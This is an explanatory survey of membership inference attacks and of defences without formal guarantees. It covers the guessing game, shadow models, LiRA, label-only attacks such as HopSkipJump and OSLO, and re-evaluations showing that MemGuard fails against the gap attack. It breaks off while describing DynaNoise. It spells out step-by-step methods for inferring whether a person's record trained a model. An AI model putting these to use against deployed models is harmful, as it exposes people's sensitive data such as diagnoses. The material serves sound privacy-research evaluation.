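# Defences against membership inference without formal guarantees

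## What membership inference is and what an empirical defence promises

Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the data used to train a machine-learning model, called the target model. The attacker already has the record, which might be a patient's file or a photograph. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. The idea predates its use on machine learning. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, trace it to Homer and colleagues, who used published statistics about a genomics dataset to tell whether a given genome was in it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied it to classifiers, including some on Google's and Amazon's commercial prediction services, and proposals for defences followed.

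Some defences come with a mathematical proof of a limit on what any attacker can learn, but many are supported only by tests. These defences alter the model's answers or its training, or put a second model between the attacker and the data, and their developers then show that known attacks no longer work well. The strength of this evidence depends on which attacks they tried.

### How membership can reveal a diagnosis

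*Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023), from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a model that predicts when a hospital patient will go home. An attacker who knows some facts about a person could use the model to work out whether that person's record was in the training data. The attacker would not see the record itself, but would learn that the person visited one of the hospitals that supplied the data, and roughly when. Membership reveals little if the dataset is a large sample of the general population, but it amounts to a diagnosis if the dataset contains only patients with HIV or dementia.

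*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives a sharper example. Suppose a model trained on cancer patients uses morphological data to predict their reaction to a drug. The model only predicts drug reactions, so an attacker with a victim's morphological data can't ask it whether the victim has cancer. But everyone in the training data had cancer, so an attacker who learns that the victim was in the training data also learns that the victim had cancer.

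Membership inference is a narrower harm than a model revealing things about people in general. If a model learns a real correlation between a visible trait and a genetic predisposition, anyone can use it to make inferences about people with the trait, including those whose data nobody collected. Shokri and colleagues point out that the creator of a model that generalises cannot prevent such inferences. A defence can at most limit the extra risk a person takes on by letting their record into the training set.

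### The guessing game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, formalised this extra risk as a game that most later work uses in some version. A challenger draws a training set at random from a population, trains a model on it and flips a fair coin. Depending on the result, the challenger picks either a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same population. The attacker receives the record, its true label and access to the model, and guesses which way the coin fell.

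Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. Random guessing is right half the time, so it scores 0, while a perfect attacker scores very nearly 1. The advantage also equals the true-positive rate, the share of members that the attacker identifies, minus the false-positive rate, the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly labels as members. Since members and non-members come from the same population, a record alone gives no hint about its membership, so any advantage has to come through the model.

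### Where the signal comes from

A classifier returns a confidence vector, the list of probabilities it gives to the possible labels, and predicts the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the probability of the true label shrinks. Hu and colleagues explain that training goes over a finite set of records, often tens or hundreds of times, and that modern networks have enough parameters to memorise a good deal of what they see. The model therefore fits its training records more closely than new ones, labelling them correctly more often and giving the correct label a probability closer to 1.

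This is usually called overfitting. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary, so the many existing ways to reduce it can't rule out the attack. Their counterexample is a sabotaged training procedure that plants membership information in the model's answers to secret, keyed queries and leaves its behaviour on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. The resulting model generalises about as well as one trained normally, but leaks nearly all the membership information to anyone who holds the keys.

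There is also evidence from models that were not sabotaged. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) attacked models for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. All the models had perfect accuracy on their training data. The CIFAR-10 models generalised far better, with 90% test accuracy against 65% for the ImageNet models, yet they were easier to attack when the attacker wanted to wrongly identify very few records as training data. Hu and colleagues also describe work by Long and colleagues, who correctly identified particular vulnerable records in models whose training and test accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. A defence that shrinks the average gap between training and test performance may leave such records exposed.

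### Thresholds, shadow models and the gap attack

The most direct attack calls a record a member if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, such as the average loss on the training data. Setting a threshold on the model's confidence in the true label is equivalent, because the usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of that confidence. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) improved the attack by setting a separate threshold for each class, which raised its accuracy by one to four percentage points on a set of hospital-data classifiers.

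An attacker who does not know the training data can use shadow models to choose a threshold. The attacker trains these models to imitate the target and knows exactly which records went into each one. In the procedure of Shokri and colleagues, the attacker first collects data that resembles the target's training data or, failing that, searches for synthetic inputs that the target classifies with high confidence. The attacker then trains several shadow models on this data in the same way as the target, for instance by uploading it to the same commercial service. Next, the attacker runs each shadow model on the records it was trained on and an equal number it was not, and labels the resulting confidence vectors "in" or "out". An attack classifier trained on these labelled vectors learns what the output for a member tends to look like. Finally, the attacker applies this classifier to the target's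 output for the record in question.

In 2016 the attack worked well against models that overfitted badly. On models that Google's and Amazon's services had built from 10,000 shopping records, its median precision across classes was 94% and 74% respectively. Precision is the share of records the attack called members that really were members, and guessing would give 50%. Shokri and colleagues also attacked a Google-built model trained on Texas hospital stays to predict a patient's main procedure. Precision was above 70% for half of the 100 procedures.

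The gap attack does without any of this machinery. It calls a record a member if the model labels it correctly and a non-member if the model gets it wrong. On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack is right about a member whenever the model classifies that member correctly, which happens at the rate of the training accuracy. It is right about a non-member whenever the model misclassifies it, which happens at a rate of one minus the test accuracy. The average of the two is

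attack accuracy = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

Purchase100 is a good example because many of the defence papers use it. Each record lists which of 600 products a shopper has bought, and the model sorts shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. The undefended model that Song and Mittal examined had 99.8% training accuracy and 80.9% test accuracy. The gap is 18.9 points, so the formula gives an attack accuracy of 50% + 18.9%/2 = 59.45%, close to the 59.5% they measured.

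A defence that leaves the predicted labels unchanged cannot reduce attack accuracy on this model below about 59.5%, because an attacker can ignore the probabilities and use only the labels. If such a defence is claimed to reduce attack accuracy to 50%, the evaluation must have left out this attack, which is the simplest one.

### LiRA

A single threshold treats all records alike, and they aren't alike. A blurry, untypical photograph may get a high loss even when it was in the training data, and an easy one gets a low loss either way. What matters is whether the model does better on this record than a model that had never seen it would do. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, estimates exactly that, record by record:

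1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of the available data, so that half of the models have the record in their training data and half do not.
2. For each shadow model the attacker notes the confidence p in the record's true label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)). Raw confidences pile up near 0 and 1, and after the conversion they follow something close to a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one Gaussian (a bell curve with a mean and a variance) to the scores from the models that had the record, and another to the scores from the models that did not.
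4. The attacker computes the same score for the target model and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. A large ratio means that the target behaves like a model that had the record.

LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test between two fully specified hypotheses has a higher true positive rate at the same false positive rate. LiRA only approximates this ideal test, because it reduces the whole model to one score and assumes that score is normally distributed.

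The attack takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their datasets, although they reused the same models for every record by including each record in the training data of half of them. They also describe an offline version that needs only shadow models trained without the record, so an attacker can train them in advance. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the offline attack identified at most 20% fewer members than the full one.

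LiRA remains the reference point for evaluating defences, though there is now some dispute about how far its results carry over to practice. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's advantage shrinks a good deal against models whose developers took ordinary care against overfitting.

### Why accuracy gave way to TPR at low FPR

Early papers scored an attack by its accuracy over a balanced set of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues argued that this is the wrong measure by comparing two attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right about each user with probability 50.05%. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, even though the first is a serious breach for the people it identifies and the second is useless.

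The loss-threshold attack was poor at identifying members. It had about 60% accuracy on a CIFAR-10 model, but among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which should have been the easiest to identify as members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest losses, it was right every time. Nearly all of its advantage over guessing came from recognising non-members, which does little harm.

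Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate (TPR at low FPR), which is the share of members an attack identifies when it may wrongly flag only a small share of non-members, such as 0.1%. At that false-positive rate, the loss threshold identified 0.0% of the CIFAR-10 members and LiRA identified 8.4%, although their accuracies were similar, at 59.4% and 63.8%. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, LiRA would correctly identify about 2,100 members and wrongly flag 25 non-members.

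Another common summary, the AUC, has the same problem as accuracy. It is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. More than half of that area typically comes from false-positive rates above 50%, where no sensible attacker would operate.

TPR at low FPR has since become the usual measure. *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a new attack, treats it as a primary measure and gives the AUC only as a supplement, and *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) reports it at an FPR of 0.1% for both undefended and defended models. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) connects it with EU data-protection rules, which depend on whether someone is "reasonably likely" to be able to single a person out. However,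 Baidoo and Diboo (2026) complain in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that studies of language models still rely on accuracy and AUC. TPR at low FPR is also a share of all members, so it can be low even when a few unusual people are fully exposed. Some evaluators therefore plant canaries, records that stand in for the most exposed ones, and measure the leakage on those alone.

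### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, like a customer of an online service. The service may return the whole confidence vector, only the few highest probabilities, or just the predicted label. With white-box access, the attacker has the model itself, including its weights, as when a developer publishes a model or gives it to a client to run.

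Song and Mittal compared several attacks on the same undefended Purchase100 model in 2020:

| What the attacker sees | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | Gap attack | 59.5% |
| Confidence vector | Confidence threshold for each class | 67.1% |
| Confidence vector | Neural-network attack classifier | 67.6% |
| Weights and gradients as well | Neural-network attack classifier | 73.4% |

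The differences between the rows vary with the model. On an image classifier for CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, an attacker with white-box access reached 74.3%, only slightly better than the 73.7% achieved by a confidence threshold. The white-box figures also come from a setting that favours the attacker, who, as Hu and colleagues note, already knows a significant part of the training data.

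An attacker who sees only labels can do better than the gap attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that an attacker can send many altered copies of a record, observe when the label changes, and recover much of what the confidence vector would have revealed. Hiding the probabilities therefore protects less than the table suggests.

### Empirical defences and adaptive attacks

The main alternative to heuristic defences is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a fixed factor. The guarantee holds against every attack, including those not yet invented. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise. On many tasks, a strong guarantee requires so much noise that the model loses a lot of accuracy.

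An empirical defence gives up the formal guarantee in the hope of keeping the model accurate. It has no proven limit on what it leaks, and the only evidence for it is that it has withstood the attacks tried so far. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) describes an ideal defence, under which the attacker does no better than guessing, the model is at least as accurate as before, and training takes about as long. Many papers have reported results close to this, but "no better than guessing" applies only to the particular attacker tested, who is usually chosen by the people who built the defence.

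*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) makes adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence, a condition of any credible evaluation. Song and Mittal (2020) set out the basic method, in which the attacker chooses the attack after the defence is fixed. If the defence adds noise to the outputs, the attacker trains shadow models, adds the same noise to their outputs, and learns to recognise members despite it. If the defence changes the training, the attacker trains the shadow models in the same way. Sometimes a good adaptive attack needs more thought, because the defence has moved the membership signal to something the standard score doesn't measure.

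*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies membership inference on tokenizers, which split text into the units a language model reads. One defence deletes the most revealing units from the vocabulary. It lowered the AUC to 0.548, close to guessing, against an attacker who didn't change the attack. An attacker who knew about the deletion and adjusted the statistic accordingly brought the AUC back up to 0.694.

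It is more helpful to judge a defence by where it acts than by its technique, because where it acts determines what an adaptive attacker can still use. Surveys usually sort defences by technique. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), for instance, distinguishes added noise, regularisation, ensembles of models and synthetic data.

Some defences train the model as usual and then change what it returns, for example by adding carefully chosen noise to the confidence vector. This takes little compute, works on an existing model, and can leave its accuracy unchanged. But the model itself still leaks as much as before, so the defence does nothing once an attacker has the weights. If the labels don't change, the gap attack also works as well as before. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this pattern confidence masking.

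Other defences change the training itself, by penalising the model for being easy to attack or by stopping it from becoming too confident about its training records. In principle, this can remove the membership signal from the model itself, including its weights, and narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. It often lowers test accuracy somewhat. It can also amount to confidence masking, if the training mostly makes the model's probabilities less revealing while an attacker can still identify members from its predicted labels.

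The remaining approach is to train one model on the sensitive records, use it to train a second, and deploy only the second. The second model learns either from the first model's outputs, a technique known as distillation, or from synthetic records the first model generates. It is not trained on the true labels of the sensitive records, or in some designs on the records themselves, but everything it learns derives from a model that was, so an adaptive attacker will look for any membership signal that remains.

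## MemGuard: adding crafted noise to a model's confidence scores

MemGuard (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) leaves the trained model alone and changes only the confidence vectors it returns. Many attackers at the time trained a neural network to tell members from non-members by these vectors. A small, well-chosen change to an input can make a neural network misclassify it, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers usually study adversarial examples as a threat to whoever runs the model, but MemGuard uses them as a defence by turning each confidence vector into an adversarial example for the attacker's network.

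### A stand-in for the attacker

The defender can't know which network the attacker will use, so they train a substitute, called the defence classifier. It learns from the target model's confidence vectors, which are labelled "member" for training records and "non-member" for other records. Given a record's confidence vector s, it outputs g(s), an estimate of the probability that the record is a member.

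Noise that fools the defence classifier often fools the attacker's network too, because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models trained for the same task. Jia and colleagues tried defence classifiers with two, three and four hidden layers, and MemGuard worked about equally well with each. It also worked against an attacker who used a random forest, which is not a neural network.

Jia and colleagues aim for noise that brings the defence classifier's average output to 0.5, at which it is only guessing whether a record is a member. If the noise made the classifier wrong instead, an attacker who knew this could reverse its predictions. Making every record look like a non-member would avoid that problem, but for some confidence vectors it might take so much noise that the target model's predicted label changed or the scores became useless.

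Formally, the defender looks for a random rule for drawing a noise vector n that minimises

|E[g(s + n)] − 0.5|

where E is the average over the random draws, subject to three constraints:

- The largest entry of s + n is in the same position as the largest entry of s, so the predicted label never changes.
- E[d(s, s + n)] ≤ ε. Here d is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the entries, and ε is a distortion budget that the model's provider chooses.
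- The entries of s + n are all at least 0 and add up to 1, so the result is still a valid list of probabilities.

### Finding the noise and deciding when to add it

Searching over every possible distribution of noise is impractical, so for each answer MemGuard adds either no noise or a single noise vector r. Phase I finds r, which should be the smallest noise that brings the defence classifier's output to 0.5.

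Phase I works on the model's logits, the raw scores z that a function called softmax converts into probabilities. It searches for a change e to the logits and takes softmax(z + e) as the new confidence vector. This is always a valid list of probabilities, so the third constraint takes care of itself. The search uses gradient descent to minimise a sum of three terms:

|h| + c₂ · max(0, largest other logit − logit of the predicted label) + c₃ · d

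In the first term, h is the defence classifier's raw score, which is zero exactly when its output is 0.5. The second term penalises a change of label and the third penalises large noise. The search stops as soon as h changes sign and the label is unchanged. MemGuard then multiplies c₃ by ten and searches again for smaller noise. It repeats this until a search fails, and keeps the last solution it found.

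Phase II adds r with probability p and otherwise returns the true vector. The best p has a closed form:

p = 0, if |g(s) − 0.5| ≤ |g(s + r) − 0.5|

p = min(ε / d(s, s + r), 1), otherwise.

The first line covers confidence vectors for which the noise would not bring the defence classifier's output, g, closer to 0.5. In all other cases g(s + r) is about 0.5, so the average output is about p · 0.5 + (1 − p) · g(s). This average gets closer to 0.5 as p grows, so the best choice is the largest p that the budget allows.

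Suppose a model with three classes returns (0.90, 0.06, 0.04), and the defence classifier gives a 0.9 probability that the record is a member. In Phase I, MemGuard finds that changing the scores to (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) would lower this probability to 0.5. The first label still has the highest score, and the L1 distortion is 0.35 + 0.19 + 0.16 = 0.70. With a distortion budget of 0.35, MemGuard can add the noise with probability p = 0.35/0.70 = 0.5, which makes the defence classifier's average output 0.7. A budget of 0.70 would allow the noise every time and lower the average to 0.5.

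If MemGuard made a fresh random choice for every query, an attacker could send the same record repeatedly and collect both vectors. The attacker could then calculate p from the distance between them and identify the noisy vector as the one returned with roughly that frequency. MemGuard prevents this by making the choice depend on the record. It rounds the record's features, computes a hash (a number derived from the data by a fixed rule) and uses it to seed the random number generator. The same record then always gets the same answer, and the rounding stops an attacker from getting a new draw by changing the record very slightly.

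Jia and colleagues present MemGuard as the first defence against membership inference with formal guarantees on utility loss. It guarantees that the label never changes and that the expected distortion stays within the budget. These guarantees limit what honest users lose but not what an attacker can learn, so the evidence that MemGuard protects privacy comes entirely from tests.

### The original results

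Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on three datasets. Location records where Foursquare users checked in, Texas100 is a set of Texas hospital stays sorted by main procedure, and CH-MNIST contains images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer. The attacks became less accurate as the allowed distortion grew. The accuracy of every attack fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, at an expected distortion of about 0.8 on Location and about 0.7 on CH-MNIST.

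These are large distortions. An L1 distance of 0.8 means that 40% of the total probability has moved from some labels to others, and the largest possible distance is 2.

Two of the attacks were meant to be adaptive. In one, the attacker ran Phase I on a shadow model's confidence vectors and trained the attack network on both the original and the noisy versions. This is adversarial training, then the most reliable way to make a network hard to fool. In the other, the attacker rounded every score to one decimal place to remove small noise. Neither attack did better than guessing on the Location dataset once the noise budget was large enough.

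Neither attack could use the simplest clue. In both, the attack network received only the confidence vector, sorted from largest to smallest. It did not receive the record's true label, so it had no way of telling whether the model had classified the record correctly. The gap attack uses nothing else, and its accuracy follows from the training and test accuracies that Jia and colleagues published:

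| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Best attack they tried, no defence | Gap attack, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100.0% | 60.3% | 81.1% | 69.8% |
| Texas100 | 99.98% | 51.6% | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| CH-MNIST | 99.0% | 72.0% | 63.3% | 63.5% |

On two of the three datasets, the gap attack should have done slightly better than any of the attacks tested, even without a defence. MemGuard doesn't change predicted labels, so it could not have lowered the figures in the last column.

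Jia and colleagues also compared MemGuard with several defences that change the training, including dropout and DP-SGD, and found that MemGuard gave the best trade-off between privacy and utility. But they measured utility by how closely a defended model's answers matched the undefended model's, which favours defences like MemGuard that keep the original model. A retrained model loses points whenever its answer differs, even if the new answer is right and the old one was wrong.

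### Song and Mittal's re-test

Song and Mittal rebuilt the Location and Texas100 classifiers in 2020 and attacked them with a threshold for each class instead of a neural network. To account for the defence, they set these thresholds on a shadow model that MemGuard also protected.

Besides the model's confidence in the true label, they used the entropy of the confidence vector, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one label. Members tend to have low entropy because the model is sure about them. But entropy takes no account of which label is true, so a confident mistake looks just like a confident correct answer. Song and Mittal therefore devised a modified entropy:

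Mentr(p, y) = −(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ log(1 − pᵢ)

Here p_y is the probability that the model gives to the true label y. The modified entropy falls as p_y rises, and it rises with the probability of any wrong label. When the model is fully confident, the modified entropy is zero if the answer is correct and infinite if it is wrong.

Applied to the vectors from the earlier example, with natural logarithms, the two measures give:

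| Returned vector | Entropy | Modified entropy if the first label is true | Modified entropy if the second label is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 4.72 |
| Noisy: (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.52 |

The noise brings the modified entropies of right and wrong answers closer together, but a threshold of 1 still separates them. An attacker who tuned the threshold on an undefended shadow model might well miss this, because a suitable threshold for that model could be much lower.

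Song and Mittal's results for the real classifiers follow the same pattern:

| Attack | Location, no defence | Location, MemGuard | Texas100, no defence | Texas100, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack of Jia and colleagues | 81.1% | 50.1% | 74.0% | 50.3% |
| Gap attack | 68.7% | 68.7% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Confidence threshold for each class | 76.3% | 69.1% | 79.0% | 74.1% |
| Entropy threshold for each class | 61.6% | 52.1% | 66.6% | 54.6% |
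| Modified-entropy threshold for each class | 78.1% | 68.8% | 79.4% | 74.0% |

The best attack on the defended Location model was right 69.1% of the time, whereas Jia and colleagues had reported 50.1%. On Texas100, the best attack was the gap attack, which does not use the confidence scores. It was right 74.2% of the time, compared with the 50.3% they had reported.

The entropy attack's accuracy fell nearly to that of random guessing, so MemGuard hides much of the difference in how members' and non-members' confidence vectors are spread out. The accuracy of the two attacks that use the true label fell only to that of the gap attack. They could still use whether the model's prediction was correct, but almost nothing else.

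Song and Mittal attribute the original result to weak adaptive attacks. Rounding to one decimal place fails when the noise is large. Adversarial training generalises poorly, so a network trained this way on the shadow model's vectors still misclassifies new vectors when the noise is well chosen.

### Measuring confidence through labels alone

Song and Mittal's figures suggest that MemGuard limits attackers to the accuracy of the gap attack. The label-only attacks that Choquette-Choo and colleagues developed in 2021 can be considerably more accurate. They use altered copies of a record and rely on the fact that a record is more likely to be a member if it withstands larger changes before its label flips.

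The reasoning is easiest to see in logistic regression, a simple model with two classes. It computes a weighted sum of the features, w·x + b, and converts this into a probability p. The record's distance from the decision boundary, where the label flips, is

distance = log(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and is the same for every record. Distance and confidence therefore carry the same information. If p is 0.90, the distance is 2.20/‖w‖. A defence could report 0.55 instead, which would imply a distance of only 0.20/‖w‖, but the record would stay where it was. An attacker could find its true distance by moving the input until the label flipped. Deep networks are not linear, but they are roughly linear close to any given record, so Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected the relationship to hold approximately. They tried three ways of measuring it.

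The attack that needs the fewest queries uses ordinary image alterations. The attacker rotates a picture by a few degrees in each direction, or shifts it by a pixel or two, and notes which copies the model classifies correctly. A small network trained on a shadow model's outputs then uses this pattern to predict whether the picture was in the training data. Rotation takes three queries, including the original picture, and shifts of d pixels take 4d + 1. On CIFAR-10, these attacks beat the gap attack by three to four percentage points when the attacker chose the size of the alteration well. They worked best against models trained with the same alterations, because those models had learned the altered copies too.

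A more precise attack uses an algorithm called HopSkipJump to estimate the distance to the boundary directly. The algorithm starts from an input that the model misclassifies and moves along the boundary towards the record, checking labels as it goes. Its final distance from the record is the membership score, and a record that the model misclassifies scores zero. With about 2,500 queries per record, this attack matched the one that used the full confidence vector. Those queries cost about 25 cents per record at one commercial service's prices at the time.

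The third attack adds random noise to many copies of the record and counts how many the model still labels correctly. When the features are yes-or-no, as in shopping and hospital data, the attacker instead flips each one with a small probability. This was the best label-only attack with fewer than 300 queries, but HopSkipJump did better with more.

An attacker can also combine methods by measuring the boundary distance of several shifted copies of a record. On CIFAR-100 this reached 89.2%, compared with 88.1% for the confidence-vector attack. On CIFAR-10, the combined attack needed about 12,500 queries per record to outperform all the others.

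Choquette-Choo and colleagues then tested MemGuard in its strongest form, with no limit on how far it could change the scores as long as the label stayed the same. For tabular data they used the random-noise attack with 10,000 queries per record:

| Dataset | Gap attack | Confidence-vector attack, no defence | Confidence-vector attack, MemGuard | Random-noise attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
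| Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census records) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

The 50.0% figures come from attackers who tuned their networks on undefended shadow models, so a better attacker with the same confidence scores would do at least as well as the gap attack. The random-noise attack beat the gap attack by 6 to 20 points on the first three datasets but did not improve on it on Adult.

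The target models in these tests were badly overfitted. Choquette-Choo and colleagues chose settings in which membership inference was known to work, with 1,600 training records for Location and 10,000 for the others. The results show that labels can reveal about as much as scores, but not how much a better-trained model would leak. They are also averages over all records, and they predate the use of TPR at low FPR as the usual measure.

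### Why keeping the labels sets a floor

The last column of that table had to be the same with and without MemGuard, because MemGuard returns the same label as the undefended model for every input, including altered copies of a record. A label-only attacker therefore gets the same answers and reaches the same conclusion about membership.

This argument applies to any defence that changes the scores but preserves every label, however clever the noise, and to any measure of attack success, including TPR at low FPR. Such a defence cannot reduce leakage below what an attacker can learn from the undefended model's labels alone. That leakage may be low if the model barely overfits, but this is due to the training rather than the defence. Choquette-Choo and colleagues conclude that a defence has to help close the gap between training and test accuracy.

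They also propose the gap attack as a simple check for confidence masking. If an attack that uses the scores does much worse than the gap attack, it has failed to use available information, so its low figure is not evidence of privacy. MemGuard's original Texas100 result fails this check badly, at 50.3% compared with 74.2% for the gap attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found the same warning sign in adversarial regularisation, which trains a model against a built-in attacker.

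Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because an evaluation whose best attack matches the gap attack could miss what an attacker can learn by sending altered copies. On the Texas data, doing so added another six points.

### Rounding, top-k outputs and prediction purification

Simpler kinds of confidence masking, such as rounding the scores or returning only the k highest, are older than MemGuard. The 2016 experiments that introduced shadow models included both. On a model trained on shopping records, rounding to one decimal place lowered the attack's accuracy from 92% to 89%, and returning only the top three scores did not lower it at all. Most of the signal is in the highest score, which neither method hides. Returning only the label lowered accuracy to 66%, but stronger label-only attacks were developed later.

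Prediction purification uses a second network instead of hand-made rules. *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification* (2020) describes this network, the purifier, which is trained to make the target model's confidence vectors less dispersed, so that they follow a few clear patterns and carry less information about individual inputs. The method is meant to stop both membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct an input from the model's answer.

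Unlike MemGuard, the purifier can occasionally change a label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues did not attack it, but they argue that it would fail for the same reason as MemGuard. It has no means of preventing the gap attack. The model and purifier together also form a classifier with a decision boundary, so a record's distance from that boundary should still reveal membership.

A successor, *Purifier* (2022), also tries to make members and non-members look alike in their predicted labels, and reports a negligible loss of utility. This at least addresses the right problem, but a defence that works only on the outputs can close the gap in labels only by changing some of them. If it does so by giving wrong answers for some training records, it harms the people whose data trained the model, and measuring test accuracy would not reveal those errors.

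### Fewer queries and fewer false accusations

Label-only attacks can take thousands of queries per record, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubted that limiting queries would help much, because an attacker can open several accounts. Their attacks still beat the gap attack by four points with fewer than 100 queries.

A more serious weakness was that the early attacks misclassified too many non-members as members. One cause was that they measured the distance to the decision boundary poorly. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) found that the usual version of HopSkipJump missed the nearest boundary for more than half of the records, because it looks for any change of label and can stop at a more distant boundary. A version that first tries every possible wrong label and then continues with the closest found the nearest boundary for almost all records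 and raised the TPR at low FPR.

Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) found in *OSLO* that the earlier attacks mistake many non-members for members because they compare every record's distance from the decision boundary with the same threshold. Some non-members are easy to classify and lie far from any boundary, so many of the records above the threshold are non-members, however high the attacker sets it. LiRA was a response to the same problem in attacks on confidence scores.

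OSLO, short for "one-shot label-only", adjusts its test to each record. The attacker trains a group of surrogate models on similar data, without the target's training records, and uses some of them to find a change to the record that should cause a misclassification. The attacker increases the change step by step until the other surrogates' confidence in the true label drops below a chosen level. The change is then about large enough to make a model misclassify the record if it wasn't trained on it. The attacker sends the altered record to the target model once. If the target still gives the correct label, the attacker concludes that the record is a member.

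Peng and colleagues compared OSLO with the earlier attacks on a CIFAR-10 model. They recorded the highest precision that each could reach while still finding more than 1% of the members:

| Attack | Queries per record | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of the image | about 10 | 69.2% |
| Random noise | about 700 | 61.3% |
| Boundary distance with HopSkipJump | about 6,000 | 64.5% |
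| OSLO | 1 | 96.2% |

On CIFAR-100, OSLO identified 18.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the best earlier label-only attack identified 2.7%. At a rate of 0.1%, the figures were 6.7% and 0.3%. The comparison at 1% is more reliable, because the test used only 1,000 non-members and a rate of 0.1% means just one was wrongly identified as a member. The attacker's main effort now goes into training the surrogate models rather than querying the target, and this training requires data from the same distribution as the target's.

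Peng and colleagues also ran OSLO against MemGuard and found the defence ineffective, as expected from the argument about labels. They used the stricter measure that the 2021 tests lacked, and showed that label-only attacks can identify some members with few mistakes even when MemGuard is in place.

Work on label-only attacks has continued. *XposedMIA* (2026) treats label-only attacks that need few queries as a separate category. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) studies language models that reveal only the text they generate. It describes an earlier attack, PETAL, which estimates each word's hidden probability from how close in meaning the model's output is to the text being tested.

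Some services also return an attribution map, which marks the parts of an input that contributed most to the answer. An attacker can use the map to decide which parts to alter. *TIER* (2026), which proposes a defence against such attacks, describes MemGuard as ineffective against them.

### What MemGuard still reduces

MemGuard lowers the accuracy of attackers who send each record once and rely on the scores. In Song and Mittal's tests, the best attack's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 69.1% on the Location dataset and from 79.4% to 74.2% on Texas100. To recover the lost accuracy, an attacker has to send many altered copies of each record or train surrogate models. MemGuard also defeats attackers who use a standard attack network and do not know the defence is there.

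A provider could get at least as much protection by returning only the predicted label. Every answer MemGuard gives includes that label, so an attacker who sees the label alone can't learn more than one who sees MemGuard's output. MemGuard is useful only if users need the scores, but it distorts them. In the three-class example, a user whose true score is 0.90 has an even chance of receiving 0.55 instead, and repeating the query returns the same answer.

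## DynaNoise and Neighborhood Blending: altering answers query by query

MemGuard is slow because it solves a small optimisation problem for every answer. Two defences from 2026 also leave the trained model unchanged, but alter its answers more simply. DynaNoise adds random noise to each answer, and adds more when the model is confident. Neighborhood Blending replaces each answer with an average of the model's answers for similar training records.

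In *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, Forough and Haddadi (2026) introduced DynaNoise and compared its running time with MemGuard's. MemGuard took 28 milliseconds per query, about 200 times as long as the undefended model, while DynaNoise added about 1% to the model's running time.

### How DynaNoise works

Models tend to be more confident about members, so DynaNoise treats confidence as a sign of risk. It handles each query in five steps:

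1. Compute the model's logits z and the confidence vector p.
2. Compute the entropy H(p) and turn it into a risk score, R = 1 − H(p)/log k, where k is the number of classes. R is 0 when all labels are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain.
3. Set the variance of the noise to σ² = σ₀²(1 + λR).
4. Draw Gaussian noise with this variance separately for each logit, and add it.
5. Divide the noisy logits by a temperature T, which is greater than 1, and apply softmax. A higher temperature gives a flatter list of probabilities.

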